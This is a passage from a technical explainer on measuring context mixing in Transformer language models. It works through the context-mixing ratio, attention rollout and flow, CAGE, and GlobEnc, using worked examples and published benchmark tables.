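| Value-weighted attention | 85.2 | 87.0 | 90.4 | 84.4 |
| Attention weights and a fixed half residual | 48.6 | 48.7 | 47.1 | 47.9 |
| Value-weighted attention and the real residual | 22.3 | 19.1 | 37.8 | 19.6 |
| The same with normalization | 18.8 | 14.9 | 37.3 | 16.2 |

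The real residual makes by far the largest correction. The result is also stable. BERT-base averaged between 18.3 and 18.8 percent on each of the four datasets, whose average text length ranged from 21 tokens for news to 122 for the Wikipedia passages. The 25 retrained copies averaged 17.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Individual tokens vary much more, from 1.3 to 61.3 percent in BERT-base.

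Models with fewer layers mix more per layer. BERT-tiny, with two layers, has a ratio of 37 percent, the two four-layer models have ratios of 26 and 27 percent, and BERT-large, with 24 layers, has 15 percent. This may be because a shallow model has fewer chances to bring in context and must bring in more each time.

Even when the ratio is low in every layer, mixing can add up across the model. If each layer replaced a share of the token's vector equal to the average ratio, about 8 percent of the original vector would remain after BERT-base's 12 layers, compared with 2 percent in BERT-large and 39 percent in BERT-tiny. The deepest model would therefore mix the most in total. This rough calculation ignores the feed-forward networks and treats lengths as shares, but it shows why scores for a single layer don't measure mixing across the whole model. Gradual mixing also fits another result by Brunner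 and colleagues, who could predict the original token well from its internal vector in BERT, especially in the early layers.

The ratio also calls for caution because, in BERT, the vectors of tokens in the same text point in fairly similar directions. Part of the length of a token's own vector may therefore come from a component that all the tokens share, which carries little information about the word itself. A small addition from another token could affect a prediction more than its length suggests.

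### Which tokens take in more context

In BERT-base, mixing tends to decline with depth, with a rank correlation of −0.67 between layer number and average ratio. In RoBERTa-base the decline is almost perfectly regular, with a correlation of −0.98. The mask token is an exception, with a ratio between 19 and 30 percent in BERT-base's middle and late layers, compared with 15 to 20 percent for tokens overall. Kobayashi and colleagues also found relatively high ratios for it in the other models and datasets.

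BERT's training may explain this. The model must predict a hidden word from its context, and the mask token's own vector contains nothing about that word worth preserving. Most other tokens are already correct. The model must also predict the original word at some visible positions, a few of which contain random replacements, so the safest policy is to keep a visible word that fits its context.

Common words also take in more context than rare ones in BERT-base. The rank correlation between a token's frequency rank (1 for the most common) and its mixing ratio is −0.84 with the residual connection and −0.54 once normalization is included. The earlier analysis found that common words pass on shorter vectors, so words like "the" contribute less to other tokens and also retain less of their own information. Kobayashi and colleagues compare this with older methods of text summarization and sentence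 representation, which deliberately give common words less weight.

The pattern does not hold in general, though. With normalization included, the correlation is −0.71 in BERT-large but close to zero in BERT-medium and positive in the three smallest models. Across the retrained copies of BERT-base it averages −0.36, weaker than in the original. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that only larger models have the capacity to learn this behaviour. This is possible, but two model sizes are weak evidence for it.

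### Why the ratio is so low

After the residual connection, the ratio is 22 percent in BERT-base. We would expect a ratio near 50 percent if attention produced vectors as long as those it received, so its output must be much shorter than the token's own vector. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute this partly to the value and output matrices, which shrink the vectors that pass through them.

To estimate the shrinking, they assume that all heads in a layer use the same attention weights. The heads' maps then combine into a single map $f(x)=\sum_h f^h(x)$. The singular values $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_d$ of this map measure how much it stretches or shrinks each of $d$ perpendicular directions. For a random input vector with normally distributed components,

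$$\frac{\|f(x)\|}{\|x\|}\approx\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\sigma_k^2}$$

The average factor over layers is 0.88 for BERT-base and 0.80 for BERT-large, so both models shrink vectors. BERT-mini and BERT-tiny expand them, by factors of 1.24 and 1.86, which is consistent with their higher mixing ratios.

This explanation is insufficient, because a factor of 0.88 would lower the ratio only to about 47 percent, even if everything in attention's output came from other tokens. RoBERTa-base expands vectors by a factor of 1.30 and still has a ratio of 16 percent. Most of the shrinking must therefore happen elsewhere. Kobayashi and colleagues point to their earlier finding that large attention weights tend to fall on short vectors, such as those of the separator. Averaging probably contributes too, since vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when a head adds them.

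The other proposed cause is normalization, which lowers the ratio in BERT-base from 22.3 to 18.8 percent. As in the toy example, the division cannot lower the ratio, so the learned scale $\gamma$ presumably shrinks the dimensions in which attention's output is relatively large. In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) later observed this kind of mechanism in the second normalization. The output of BERT's feed-forward networks has unusually large values in a few dimensions, and $\gamma$ tends to be small in those dimensions. In the layers where the networks changed the mixing most, the correlation between the output values and $\gamma$ was between −0.45 and −0.78.

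How much the first normalization matters depends on the model. In RoBERTa-large, it lowers the ratio only from 19.8 to 19.7 percent. In BERT, the second normalization partly undoes the first. Modarressi and colleagues found that stopping the analysis after the first normalization harms scores for the model as a whole.

### Why models can do without learned attention patterns

The low ratio may help explain some puzzling results from 2019. Teams led by Michel and by Kovaleva found that they could remove many of a Transformer's heads, or replace their attention patterns with uniform weights, with almost no loss of performance and sometimes a gain. Toneva and Wehbe gave BERT's early layers uniform attention and found that its vectors then predicted human brain activity better. Kobayashi and colleagues reason that if attention contributes only a fifth of each new vector, changing the attention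 patterns in many heads may have little effect.

This explanation is reasonable, but it isn't the only one. Several heads may do the same job, so the others compensate when one is removed. A head that attends mostly to the separator adds little, so removing it would be harmless even in a model with a high mixing ratio. The brain-activity result fits the explanation least well because it concerns early layers, where mixing is strongest. Uniform attention also still mixes tokens, so replacing the learned weights with uniform ones tests whether the model needs a particular attention pattern, while the ratio measures the amount of mixing.

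### When normalization comes before attention

Most current language models, as noted earlier, normalize before attention. Many also use RMSNorm, a simpler normalization that divides by the root mean square of the components without subtracting their mean. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, carried the decomposition over to two such model families, Llama and Qwen. What token $j$ supplies to token $i$ becomes

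$$u_j=\sum_h\alpha^h_{i,j}\,f^h\!\left(\frac{x_j}{\mathrm{RMS}(x_j)}\odot\gamma\right)\ \text{ for } j\neq i$$

and token $i$ again adds its own vector $x_i$ to its term. The output of the attention block is simply the sum of these terms, without a normalization on top. Each divisor now depends only on the token that supplies the vector, so removing one token's term would not rescale the others. Google's Gemma 2 is a hybrid that normalizes both before attention and after it, just before the addition. There, Liang and colleagues again need a divisor that depends on all the tokens together.

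Normalizing first also keeps the length of a token's vector from affecting what the token passes on. Suppose C's vector in the toy example were twice as long, (2, 4, −6). The attention output would be the same as before, because the normalized vector is the same. But that output would be added to a longer vector, so the mixing ratio would fall from 12 to about 7 percent.

The first token is an extreme case. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.2-3B, this token's vector reaches a length of 593 in the middle layers, about 14 times the typical length at later positions. Normalization removes that length before attention, so the first token, which is usually the attention sink, can still pass on very little.

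Ordinary tokens' vectors grow too, because every block adds to them and nothing shortens them again. A late block therefore has less effect on the vector unless its own output is also larger. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, point out that late layers could compensate by learning larger weights, but that weight decay, a common training technique that penalizes large weights, discourages this. BERT avoids this growth by rescaling the vector after each addition. As *SiameseNorm* (2026) explains, this gives each block more influence but makes training less stable.

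Recent measurements of newer models use quantities related to the context-mixing ratio, not the ratio itself. Csordás and colleagues divided the length of attention's output by the length of the vector it is added to, in Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems. The result was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. This quantity includes what a token takes from itself, so it does not measure mixing alone.

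An intervention by Csordás and colleagues provides further evidence for the drop. They skipped one layer at a time for the earlier part of a text and measured how much the computation at later positions changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had barely any effect, except for a few layers near the top, so later positions depend little on what these layers compute at earlier ones. Yet the same layers mattered a great deal for predicting the next word at the current position, which shows that a layer that mixes little can still be important.

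Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, place the decline earlier. They examined models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters and defined a "mixing score" as the average entropy of the attention weights, which is high when a token spreads its attention widely. The score was high in at most the first fifth of the layers, then fell sharply as the first token's vector grew and the heads shifted attention weight to it. Because the score uses only the weights, it does not measure what share of a token's new vector comes from context.

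*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) gives more direct evidence that sinks limit mixing. In Gemma 7B, changing one token of a text altered the model's internal vectors much more when the text lacked the special token that normally opens it. Heads can use that token as a no-op.

Some developers now treat the shrinking influence of late layers as a flaw to correct. The team behind the Kimi models calls it dilution, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), and has proposed Attention Residuals, which replace the plain sum with a weighted sum of earlier layers' outputs. The model computes the weights separately for each token, with a softmax over the layers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on an 80-billion-parameter language model, describes a version that groups layers into blocks to save memory. In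 such a model, a token no longer keeps its old vector with a fixed weight of 1. The decomposition could still hold the layer weights fixed, as it does the attention weights, but the context-mixing ratio would then depend on them as well as on the lengths of the vectors.

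## Attention rollout: combining the layers by multiplying matrices

The context-mixing ratio describes one layer, but explaining a classifier's decision requires tracing the final CLS vector back through all the layers to the input words. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to do this, attention rollout and attention flow. Rollout multiplies the layers' matrices of attention weights and uses no other information. GlobEnc applies the same multiplication to better layer scores, so it has some of rollout's weaknesses.

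### A sum over paths

Attention rollout connects every token in one layer to every token in the layer below. The weight of each connection is the share of the upper token's vector that supposedly comes from the lower token. If CLS takes 0.5 of its vector from "good", and "good" took 0.3 of its vector from "not" one layer earlier, the path from "not" through "good" to CLS has a weight of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Rollout adds up the weights of all paths between an input word and CLS. In BERT-base, a text of 100 tokens has 10²² such paths for each word, but matrix multiplication gives the sum without listing them.

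Let $A^{(\ell)}$ be the attention matrix of layer $\ell$, averaged over heads, and $I$ the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Rollout computes

$$\hat A^{(\ell)}=\tfrac12A^{(\ell)}+\tfrac12I,\qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ is the score of input token $j$ for token $i$ in the last layer. The halves come from the residual connection, which adds the output of attention to the old vectors, the rows of $X$. Rollout treats the value and output matrices as if they left every vector unchanged, so the new vectors are $(A^{(\ell)}+I)X$. Each row of $A^{(\ell)}+I$ sums to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema divide by 2. The residual's fixed weight of one half comes from this normalization and was not measured in a model.

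Because rollout uses raw weights, it also counts BERT's no-op attention to separators in full. At the level of attention that Clark and colleagues found in layers 6 to 10, the formula moves about a quarter of a token's remaining score to the separators in each layer, and little of it moves back. By a rough calculation, about 70 percent of the score would be on the separators after these five layers.

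Averaging the heads is a further simplification. Jo, Jang and Park (2025), in *GMAR*, instead weighted each head in an image classifier by the size of its gradient. When they removed pixels in order of importance, the area under the class-probability curve fell from 12.17 with plain rollout to 10.64 (lower is better). Grad-CAM, an older gradient method, scored 10.09, but it did worse than both other methods when they added pixels in order of importance.

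### A two-token example

Suppose that a model has two tokens and two layers. In both layers, token 1 gives itself an attention weight of 0.2 and token 2 a weight of 0.8, while token 2 gives token 1 a weight of 0.4 and itself 0.6. With the fixed half residual,

$$\hat A=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0.44&0.56\\0.28&0.72\end{pmatrix}$$

Two paths lead from token 1 in the last layer to input token 1. One stays at token 1 and has a weight of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The other passes through token 2 and has a weight of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The weights sum to 0.44, so according to rollout, token 2 contributed more to token 1's final vector than token 1 did.

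Now suppose that someone has measured the mixing and found that each token takes only 0.2 of its new vector from the other, close to the average in BERT-base. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}^2=\begin{pmatrix}0.68&0.32\\0.32&0.68\end{pmatrix}$$

The scores for token 1 are now 0.68 and 0.32, so the most important input token is token 1 itself. The attention weights are the same as before, and so is token 2's row in each layer, because the half residual happens to give it the right ratio. The scores changed only because the half residual had made the share that token 1 takes from token 2 too large in each layer, at 0.4 instead of 0.2.

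### Attention flow

Attention flow uses the same network of tokens but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. An input token's score is the maximum flow, the largest amount that can pass between that token and the chosen token in the last layer. No pipe may carry more than its capacity, and every token in between must pass on exactly what it receives.

A path can therefore carry as much as its narrowest pipe allows, whereas in rollout its weight is the product of all the weights along it. Paths that share a pipe also share its capacity, so the total flow can be less than the sum over paths. In the two-token example with the half residual, the flow between token 1 in the last layer and input token 1 is 0.6 along the direct path and 0.2 through token 2, or 0.8 in total. For input token 2 it is 0.4 + 0.4, also 0.8. This tie fits Abnar and Zuidema's observation that flow tends to spread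 importance over a set of tokens without distinguishing sharply among them.

Flow also takes far more computation than rollout. With $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, the computation grows as $dn^2$ for rollout and as $d^2n^4$ for flow. For 12 layers and 100 tokens, these expressions come to 120,000 and about 14 billion. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) keeps the maximum-flow calculation but no longer uses raw attention weights as the capacities.

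### The original tests

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small Transformer with six layers to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model should rely on "key" and ignore "cabinets". It was right 96 percent of the time. They replaced each word in turn with a token for unknown words, recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared these "blank-out" scores with the scores for CLS. They also made the comparison with input gradients. The average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences were:

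| Score | Blank-out, layer 1 | Blank-out, layer 3 | Blank-out, layer 6 | Gradient, layer 1 | Gradient, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

In the last layer, both methods improve clearly on attention weights. But the first layer's attention weights do almost as well as rollout over all six layers (0.69 against 0.71 for blank-out, and 0.53 against 0.54 for gradients). In this model, rollout mostly recovers information already visible in the first layer.

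In layer 1, rollout differs from the attention weights only by the half residual, which raises the score of CLS itself and leaves the order of all other tokens unchanged. The drop from 0.69 for the attention weights to 0.32 for rollout must therefore come from the rank of CLS alone. Part of rollout's rise in later layers may occur because this extra score for CLS fades as the layers accumulate.

The advantage almost disappeared on a more realistic model, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), fine-tuned to classify film review sentences. On 100 sentences, the last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for attention weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods make many simplifying assumptions.

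### What repeated multiplication does

Every matrix in the product has nonnegative entries and rows that sum to 1, so multiplying by it replaces each row of the product so far with a weighted average of those rows. An average cannot be more extreme than the values that go into it, so the range of values across the rows cannot grow. If the rows become identical, rollout gives every token in the last layer the same explanation.

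Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, measured how quickly this happens. They used the Dobrushin coefficient, half the summed absolute difference between the two most dissimilar rows of a matrix $P$:

$$\kappa(P)=\tfrac12\max_{i,k}\sum_j|P_{ij}-P_{kj}|$$

The coefficient is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if at least one pair of rows has no overlap. In the two-token example with the half residual, it is 0.4 after one layer and 0.16 after two. After 12 such layers it would be about 0.00002, and both tokens would have a row of about (0.33, 0.67).

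Biccari and colleagues trained Transformers to predict people's age from 72 blood measurements and similar variables, with one token for each. The coefficient of the average rollout fell from 0.17 in models with three layers to 0.0000015 in models with 20, but the models explained 69 to 70 percent of the variation in age at every depth. Rollout made the tokens in the deeper models look almost interchangeable, even though the task did not require more mixing.

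The fixed residual weight of 0.5 seems to largely determine this rate. If all tokens had the same attention row, only the residual would distinguish them, and the coefficient after $L$ layers would be $2^{-L}$. The measured values are less than twice this number at every depth. With a residual weight of 0.8, by the same calculation, the coefficient after 20 layers would be 0.012, about 12,000 times as large as $2^{-20}$.

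The decline is not inevitable. Biccari and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{n-2}{2(n-1)}\;\le\;\kappa(\hat A^{(\ell)})\;\le\;\frac{1+\kappa(A^{(\ell)})}{2}$$

With many tokens, the lower limit is close to one half, so a single layer can shrink the differences by at most about half. The upper limit can be close to 1 when tokens attend to very different things, so depth alone does not guarantee that the rows converge.

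Identical rows may still be useful, because the row that all tokens share can favor some inputs. This row was much further from equal shares in trained models than in untrained ones. But it cannot show a user why one token differs from another. Its ranking of the variables also had almost no correlation with a gradient-based estimate of each variable's effect on the prediction, although the two methods agreed on some of the top six.

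Large pretrained models show the same discrepancy. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, found a coefficient of 0.0022 for the average rollout of DINOv2-L, an image model with 24 layers. If rollout described the model correctly, the model's vectors for different parts of an image would be nearly the same and could not be used to label individual pixels, yet they work well for that task. Rola concludes that the vectors stay distinct because of something rollout leaves out or simplifies, such as the value matrices, the feed-forward networks or the real strength of the residual connection. In an extreme case from the same paper, two tokens attend only to each other. The half residual gives both the row (0.5, 0.5), so their rollout rows are identical after a single layer.

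### Collapse onto the first token

In models that generate text, the first token can attend only to itself, so a path that reaches it never leaves. Every later token gives the first token some attention, because softmax weights are never exactly zero. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that multiplying attention matrices without a residual moves all of each row's weight to the first token as the number of layers grows, provided the model's weights stay within certain bounds. Abnar and Zuidema had already warned that rollout would favor early tokens in such models and suggested correcting for how many tokens each position can see.

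Adding a fixed half residual does not prevent the collapse. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, replaced the halves with a separate weight $\lambda_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\hat A^{(\ell)}=\lambda_\ell A^{(\ell)}+(1-\lambda_\ell)I$$

They proved, under similar conditions, that the weight collapses onto the first token if the sum of the $\lambda_\ell$ grows without limit, as it does when $\lambda_\ell$ is the same positive value in every layer, and does not collapse if the sum stays finite. They then used the lengths of the vectors before and after attention to estimate $\lambda_\ell$ in ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. Unlike the context-mixing ratio, this $\lambda_\ell$ includes what a token receives from itself through attention.

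Herasimchyk and colleagues compared rollout with the average gradient of the predicted next token at each position of the input. They measured how far the scores would have to move to make the two profiles match, as a fraction of the text's length. Across three collections of text, this distance averaged 0.62 without a residual, 0.60 with the fixed half residual and 0.09 with the measured weights. On texts of 2,048 tokens, the benefit of the measured weights varied more. They lowered the distance from 0.74 to 0.06 in the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B, but only from 0.15 to 0.14 in the 30-layer BLOOM-7B1.

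This is strong evidence against the fixed half in deep models, but it is about the influence of positions, not of particular words. The profiles are averages over many texts, and for half of the models Herasimchyk and colleagues removed the influence of content on attention. A rollout that gets the average influence of the tenth position right could still highlight the wrong word in a particular sentence.

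### One number per pair of tokens

Rollout's more basic weakness, which better layer scores cannot fix, is that it reduces whatever one token passes to another to a single number. The next layer's score therefore cannot depend on the content that was passed.

Suppose token $k$ has the vector (1, 1) after the first layer, where the first component came from token $j$ and the second from $k$ itself. Measured by length, each token contributed half. If the next layer's value matrix keeps only the second component, nothing that token $i$ receives from $k$ comes from $j$. If the matrix keeps only the first component, all of it comes from $j$. Rollout attributes half to $j$ in both cases.

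The formulas show what is missing. With one head per layer, fixed attention weights, and no normalization, biases or feed-forward networks, the path from $j$ through $k$ to $i$ contributes

$$\alpha^{(2)}_{i,k}\,\alpha^{(1)}_{k,j}\;x_j\,M^{(1)}M^{(2)},\qquad M^{(\ell)}=W_V^{(\ell)}W_O^{(\ell)}$$

Rollout keeps the two weights and drops the vector and the matrices. Replacing each weight with a length, as in value-weighted attention, accounts for how much each matrix stretches a vector on average, but not for whether the second matrix preserves what the first one produced. Rollout also adds the weights of two paths even if they deliver opposite vectors, because nonnegative scores cannot cancel. A later method, DecompX, carries the vectors themselves through the layers and gets better results in masking tests.

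### Chaining scores across generated text

The same idea of summing over paths also works between the steps of a generated answer. When a language model solves a mathematics problem in several sentences, the last sentence may depend on the question mainly through the sentences in between. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, introduced a method called CAGE that follows these indirect routes. Any existing attribution method first scores how much each generated token or sentence depends on everything before it. CAGE sets negative scores to zero, scales each row to sum to 1 as rollout does, and places the rows in a matrix $A$. The total influence is then

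$$Y=A(I-A)^{-1}=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots$$

Here $A$ covers direct influence, $A^2$ covers influence through one intermediate step, and so on. The series ends because each step depends only on earlier ones. Unlike in rollout, the steps are pieces of text instead of layers, and every path ends when it reaches the prompt.

Walker and Ewetz tested chaining on four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families with five attribution methods, comparing it with the usual practice of adding up only the direct scores for the prompt. On mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, they counted how many of the relevant sentences received close to an equal share of the score. Chaining improved this measure in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40 percent on average. It also did better in all 120 comparisons in which they deleted prompt sentences in order of importance and tracked the probability of the original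 answer, with average gains of 11 to 16 percent.

The evidence for the row normalization is weaker. Removing it made the results clearly worse on Qwen 3 8B when the scores came from deleting sentences, but removing it made them slightly better when the scores combined attention and gradients. In that case, most of the benefit came from including the indirect paths at all.

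## GlobEnc: scoring the whole encoder layer and rolling it out

GlobEnc multiplies matrices across layers as rollout does, but uses measured contributions instead of attention weights. Modarressi and colleagues extended Kobayashi and colleagues' decomposition, which stops halfway through a BERT layer, to the layer's output. On BERT-base, GlobEnc's scores correlated with gradient-times-input saliency at 0.72 to 0.78, compared with −0.24 to 0.13 for ordinary rollout. Most of the improvement comes from including value vectors and the real residual connection, which earlier methods already did.

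### The algorithm

GlobEnc needs one ordinary run of the model and no gradients. In each layer, it scores every pair of tokens $i$ and $j$ in four steps:

1. Add up the vectors that token $j$ supplies to token $i$ through all the heads. If $j$ is token $i$ itself, also add its old vector, which the residual connection preserves. The result is $u_j$, as in the decomposition of the first normalization.
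2. Put $u_j$ through the first layer normalization, dividing by the standard deviation of the complete vector $z_i^+$.
3. Carry the result along the second residual connection and through the second normalization, dividing by the standard deviation of the complete vector $\tilde z_i^+$.
4. Take the length of the final vector.

With subscripts to distinguish the learned weights of the two normalizations, this gives

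$$\tilde z_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{u_j-m(u_j)}{s(z_i^+)}\odot\gamma_1,\qquad \tilde x_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{\tilde z_{i\leftarrow j}-m(\tilde z_{i\leftarrow j})}{s(\tilde z_i^+)}\odot\gamma_2,\qquad N_{ij}=\|\tilde x_{i\leftarrow j}\|$$

GlobEnc then multiplies the matrices of all $L$ layers:

$$R=N^{(L)}\cdots N^{(2)}N^{(1)}$$

The explanation is the row of $R$ for CLS, since the classifier takes in only the final CLS vector. GlobEnc doesn't need Abnar and Zuidema's fixed half residual, because $u_i$ already contains the actual residual. For a text of 100 tokens, each layer requires 10,000 vectors, one for each pair of tokens, and each vector has 768 numbers.

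Modarressi and colleagues show results for two film review sentences that BERT classified correctly. GlobEnc highlights "meaningful" in "a deep and meaningful film" and "waste" in "big fat waste of time." These explanations are plausible, but that alone does not make them faithful.

### What is left of the feed-forward network

The feed-forward network, which comes between the two normalizations, can strengthen or erase part of what another token has supplied. GlobEnc omits this network's output because the output of a non-linear function can't be naturally divided among its inputs. Suppose that one token contributes 2 to some component and another contributes −1, and that the network replaces negative numbers with zero, as in the original Transformer. Their sum, 1, would stay the same, but if the contributions were processed separately, they would become 2 and 0, which add up to 2.

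Write $F_i=\mathrm{FFN}(\tilde z_i)$ for the network's output. The layer's output is then exactly

$$\tilde x_i=\sum_j\tilde x_{i\leftarrow j}+\frac{F_i-m(F_i)}{s(\tilde z_i^+)}\odot\gamma_2+\text{bias terms}$$

GlobEnc keeps the $\tilde z_i$ term and drops the feed-forward output $F_i$. The feed-forward network still has one indirect effect on the scores within the layer, because the second normalization divides by the standard deviation of $\tilde z_i^+=F_i+\tilde z_i$.

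To see how much this effect can do, write $C(u)=u-m(u)$ for centring and combine the two normalizations:

$$N_{ij}=\frac{\big\|\gamma_2\odot C\big(\gamma_1\odot C(u_j)\big)\big\|}{s(z_i^+)\,s(\tilde z_i^+)}$$

The denominator does not depend on $j$, so if the network's output doubles the second standard deviation, every score in token $i$'s row halves and the shares within the row stay the same. Given the vectors $u_j$, only centring and the learned weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ can change those shares.

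### Rows of different sizes

The size of a row still matters once GlobEnc multiplies the layers. In the two-token example with measured mixing, where each token took 0.2 from the other, token 1's final scores were 0.68 and 0.32. Now suppose that token 2 has half the divisor in the first layer, so that its row is (0.4, 1.6) instead of (0.2, 0.8). Token 1's final row becomes

$$0.8\,(0.8,\,0.2)+0.2\,(0.4,\,1.6)=(0.72,\,0.48)$$

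Token 2's share has risen from 32 to 40 percent, because every path through it now counts double.

This effect would disappear if GlobEnc scaled each row to sum to 1. A layer's feed-forward network would then affect only the scores of later layers, through the vectors those layers receive. Modarressi and colleagues do not include this scaling in their formulas. They normalize rows only in a comparison method that adds a fixed half residual to value-weighted attention. Their demonstration code also passes the unscaled lengths to the rollout routine, then rescales each row for the heat map so that the largest score is 1.

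With unscaled rows, the network can therefore reduce the weight of some paths. If it adds a large vector to a token, the divisor usually grows and paths through that token count for less. This correction is crude because the network computed the added vector from $\tilde z_i$, which came from the input tokens, so their influence may have increased. In the last layer, the divisor does not affect the explanation's ranking because it scales the whole CLS row.

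Unscaled rows can also make the product shrink or grow with depth. If every row summed to 1, the rows of the product would too, so the scores could not all vanish. *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with GlobEnc, applied GlobEnc to image classifiers and found that its scores shrank almost to zero on EVA Large but not on ViT Base. Shrinking all scores by the same factor would preserve their ranking, but the ranking can suffer if they shrink unevenly or become too small for the computer to distinguish. *SkipPLUS* proposed applying an attribution method once from each starting layer and adding up the resulting maps.

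### What each component adds

Modarressi and colleagues tested eight kinds of layer score by rolling each one out and comparing the CLS row with saliency. They fine-tuned BERT-base separately on SST-2, on the hate speech dataset HateXplain, and on MNLI, where the model must decide how one sentence relates logically to another. For every text in the validation sets, they calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of token scores. The averages were:

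| Layer score | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weight and fixed half residual (ordinary rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weight and measured context-mixing ratio | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Value-weighted attention | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Value-weighted attention and fixed half residual | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Value-weighted attention and real residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
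| The same with the first normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same with both normalizations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

One likely reason ordinary rollout does poorly is that BERT's no-op attention moves much of the score to the separators. Adding the fixed half residual does not help, and on SST-2 it worsens the agreement. Abnar and Zuidema, using a different model and gradient measure, found weak positive correlations on such sentences, at most 0.14.

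Between 79 and 90 percent of GlobEnc's improvement over value-weighted attention comes from the real residual, depending on the dataset. Adding both normalizations raises the correlation by a further 0.03 to 0.06. The correlation also varies less across texts. On SST-2, its standard deviation falls from 0.20 for value-weighted attention to 0.13 with the residual and 0.12 with both normalizations added.

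If we start from attention weights instead, value vectors bring the larger gain. They add 0.55 on SST-2, and the residual then adds 0.29. The third row of the table shows the opposite order. Modarressi and colleagues removed each token's attention to itself, scaled its attention to the other tokens to match the context-mixing ratio measured by GlobEnc, and gave the rest to the token itself. This raised the correlation over plain attention weights by 0.30 on SST-2 and 0.41 on HateXplain. The mixed method takes the amount of mixing from GlobEnc but still divides it among the other tokens by attention weight. Its correlation is 0.58 below GlobEnc's on SST-2 and 0.19 below on HateXplain, so the effect of ignoring the value vectors varies a good deal between tasks.

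### The opposing normalizations

The oddest result is the drop from 0.73 to −0.21 when the analysis includes the first normalization but not the second. A more complete account of the layer should not do worse than attention weights. The amount of mixing is unlikely to be the cause, because the first normalization lowers BERT-base's average context-mixing ratio only slightly. The normalization's effect on the relative lengths of the tokens' contributions must matter more.

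Modarressi and colleagues found outliers in both sets of learned weights, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. They defined an outlier as a weight at least three standard deviations from the mean, and other researchers had already found that such weights strongly affect a model's performance. A single outlier can also have a large effect on a vector's length. If a vector has 768 equal components and $\gamma_1$ multiplies one of them by 20 and leaves the others unchanged, that component supplies 34 percent of the squared length. A length measured after this multiplication therefore partly reflects how large each token's vector is in one dimension.

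Modarressi and colleagues found strong negative correlations between the outliers of the two normalizations across BERT-base's layers, and they speculate that the two effects partly cancel. This could happen because, apart from the centring between the two steps, the combined formula multiplies each dimension of $C(u_j)$ by the product of its two weights. If $\gamma_2$ multiplies the enlarged component by 1/20, the product is 1 and the distortion disappears.

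The three-token example is a less perfect case. Before normalization, C's own contribution makes up 79 percent of the summed lengths of the tokens' contributions. The first normalization scales the first dimension by 0.2, and C's share rises to 83 percent. If the second normalization scales that dimension by 3, C's share falls to 77 percent, close to the original 79 percent.

The ablation fits this explanation. If the two sets of weights cancelled completely, GlobEnc would give almost the same shares as the version with the residual and no normalization. Their correlations with saliency are close. But a negative correlation between outliers does not show that their products are near 1. A direct test would replace the outlier weights in the formula with ordinary values and check whether the first normalization still makes the results worse. Modarressi and colleagues do not report such a test.

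Another, simpler reason to be wary of stopping after the first normalization is that rollout joins one layer's output to the next layer's input, so a score measured in the middle of the layer describes the wrong vector. The version with only the residual has the same problem, but it doesn't include the large weights that distort vector lengths.

### One layer or all twelve

The improvement from the residual appears almost only after rollout. Modarressi and colleagues compared the CLS row of a single layer with the rollout up to that layer on SST-2:

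| Layer score | Layer 6 alone | Rollout to layer 6 | Layer 12 alone | Rollout to layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-weighted attention | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| With real residual | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| With both normalizations | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

Within a single layer, the three scores are nearly indistinguishable because the residual adds CLS's old vector to CLS's contribution to itself and changes no other entry in the CLS row, so the order of the words stays the same. Over several layers, the order does change, because the residual determines how much of each word remains at its own position until CLS takes information from there.

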